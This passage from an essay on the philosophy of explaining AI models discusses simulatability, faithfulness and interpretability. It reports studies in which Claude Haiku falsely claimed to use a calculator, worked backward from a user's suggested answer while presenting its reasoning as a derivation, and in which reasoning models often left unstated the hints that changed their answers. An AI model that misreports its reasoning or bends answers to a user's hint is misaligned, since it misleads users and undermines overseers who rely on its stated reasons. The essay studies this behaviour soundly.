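A high score wouldn't prove that an explanation is true, either. Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 would have nearly perfect precision for two-digit sums, because carrying and Haiku's actual mechanism give the same totals. Simulatability tests vary the model's inputs and check its outputs, so they can identify explanations that lead to bad predictions, but they can't distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs.

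### Do models state the reasons that moved them?

An explanation is faithful if the stated reasons match the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either faithfulness or simulatability without the other. Haiku's account of carrying is easy to use but unfaithful. A complete list of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, as Chen and colleagues point out, but nobody could predict an answer by reading it.

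Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that this text can accurately describe how the model reached its answer. When Haiku calculated the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it was. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

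In another version of the cosine problem, the user said that he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's last step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its written reasoning presented the answer as following from the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to reach the new one. When they did the same with the square root, Haiku still gave the correct result. Anyone can run this test without access to the weights by starting a second conversation with a different hint.

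A model's stated reason can also pass a more demanding test. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was thirty weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked Haiku to choose one more symptom to ask about. The model chose disturbed vision and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found features for pre-eclampsia in the model, although nobody had used the word before it made its choice. When they suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite instead, which would fit a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. This showed that the explanation had correctly named something that affected the answer.

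A person who simulated a competent doctor would have arrived at the same reason. Simulation worked here but failed for the sum, probably because the training texts contain many discussions that link such symptoms to diagnoses, but only the written results of people's arithmetic. This is a guess from two cases, and Lindsey and colleagues stress that the medical example was a simple, textbook one.

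Anthropic tested faithfulness on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to models that reason at length before answering, asking each question once without a hint and once with one. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Averaged over the six kinds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent.

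Because the two versions of a question differed only in the hint, we have good reason to think that the hint usually caused the switch. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it is much better controlled than anything an observer could do with Abel's neighbour, whose morning can't be repeated with one thing changed. A model that doesn't mention the hint has not necessarily written anything false, since the professor's remark may have led it to reconsider the question and then give good arguments for the new answer. But a reader of those arguments would still be wrong about what the model would have answered without the hint.

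Both of those models are out of date, and we can't infer from results for six kinds of hint how often a newer model omits other influences. The later evidence doesn't suggest that developers can easily fix the problem with training. *Would this change your answer?* also tested models with hints, and the models trained to explain themselves did poorly.

### When is an incomplete account enough?

Nobody can state a complete mechanism for a large model, so we need to decide which incomplete accounts are good enough. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set out what makes an explanation valid in mechanistic interpretability, and then list explanatory virtues for choosing among the valid ones. These virtues come from several traditions in the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn, for example, valued theories that are accurate, simple and wide in scope. The physicist David Deutsch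 looks for explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing any detail would spoil them. Philosophers in a tradition going back to Hempel value general laws.

The account of how Haiku adds does well by most of these standards. It covers many sums, as well as the date of a journal, and it is fairly hard to vary. If we replaced the step for 6 + 9 with one for 6 + 8, the account would no longer explain why the answer ends in 5. The schoolbook method is simpler, covers every sum and is just as hard to vary, but we reject it because the interventions showed that Haiku doesn't add that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore seem right to ask whether an explanation is valid before they ask how virtuous it is, since we could otherwise choose a simple and general explanation that is false of the model.

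What we need to know also depends on whether we want to understand the model or use it to understand something else. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can learn about the world from a machine-learning model without knowing in detail how it works. In her view, the usual obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing they are studying. If a network distinguishes malignant moles from harmless ones by their appearance, doctors can learn from it because they have independent evidence that appearance is related to the disease, and a full diagram of the network wouldn't supply that evidence.

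Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, make a similar distinction. They call a model interpretable if we can understand or approximate its inner workings, and explainable if we can connect these workings with what we already know about the subject. They hold that explainability always needs some interpretability, but they require very little, so their view is closer to Sullivan's than it sounds. For example, physicists often train a network to imitate a slow computer simulation. Gambhir and colleagues accept that the network's inner workings may remain obscure as long as the physicists know, in terms of the physics, where its results are valid.

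The sum shows why the two aims are separate. A person can learn from Haiku that 36 and 59 make 95 without knowing anything about its features, if there is good evidence that it adds correctly. Tracing those features taught researchers a good deal about Haiku but nothing new about arithmetic. But a model's workings may matter more when its answers are the only evidence on a question. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Sullivan's argument implies that how much we can understand with a language model depends on how much understanding there is in it. If a model gave a surprising answer about a disease, for instance, doctors would want to know whether it had relied on the patient's symptoms or a suggestion in the question.

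An account of the model itself can also leave things out, as the ideal gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules. Whether an omission matters depends on what we want to explain. The account of Haiku's addition omits many features that seem merely to register that the prompt is about numbers. They don't help to explain why the model wrote 95 and not 94, so omitting them does no harm when that is the question. The account also omits how the model recognised that it should add a volume number to a year. This is a serious gap if we want to know why it treated a reference list as a sum, and Lindsey and colleagues say they can't yet fill it.

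Hempel would have accepted that explanations are often incomplete, but he would have asked how we know that the part we have is true. Mechanistic interpretability has much the same danger that he saw in reliving, which is that a false story can be easy to believe. Researchers name a feature after looking at texts in which it becomes active, and then connect the named features into a story. If a graph contains features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", almost anyone can see how a model might get from them to "Austin". The story is plausible whether or not the model works that way, just as either outcome is plausible in Zilsel's example of the bombed town.

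Lindsey and colleagues took two sensible precautions against this. They named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results. They also relied mainly on changes in what the model wrote, because their method of altering features guaranteed that some of the effects inside the model would agree with the graph, and such agreement proves nothing. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento", a result they expected from the graph but that their method didn't guarantee.

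An explanation that hasn't been tested in this way may still be true. It may also be useful, as Hempel allowed that empathy is, because it can suggest which intervention to try first. But its plausibility is very weak evidence that it is true. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was very plausible, but it didn't describe how the model had added the numbers.

The test doesn't always require examining the model's internals. Someone who wants a chatbot to add up restaurant bills needs only a well-supported pattern in its answers and some idea of where that pattern stops holding. Someone else might suspect that the chatbot agreed with a customer's total only because the customer suggested it. They can check by asking again with a different total. If the answer changes to match, they have learned something true about why the chatbot agreed, even though they still don't know how it adds.
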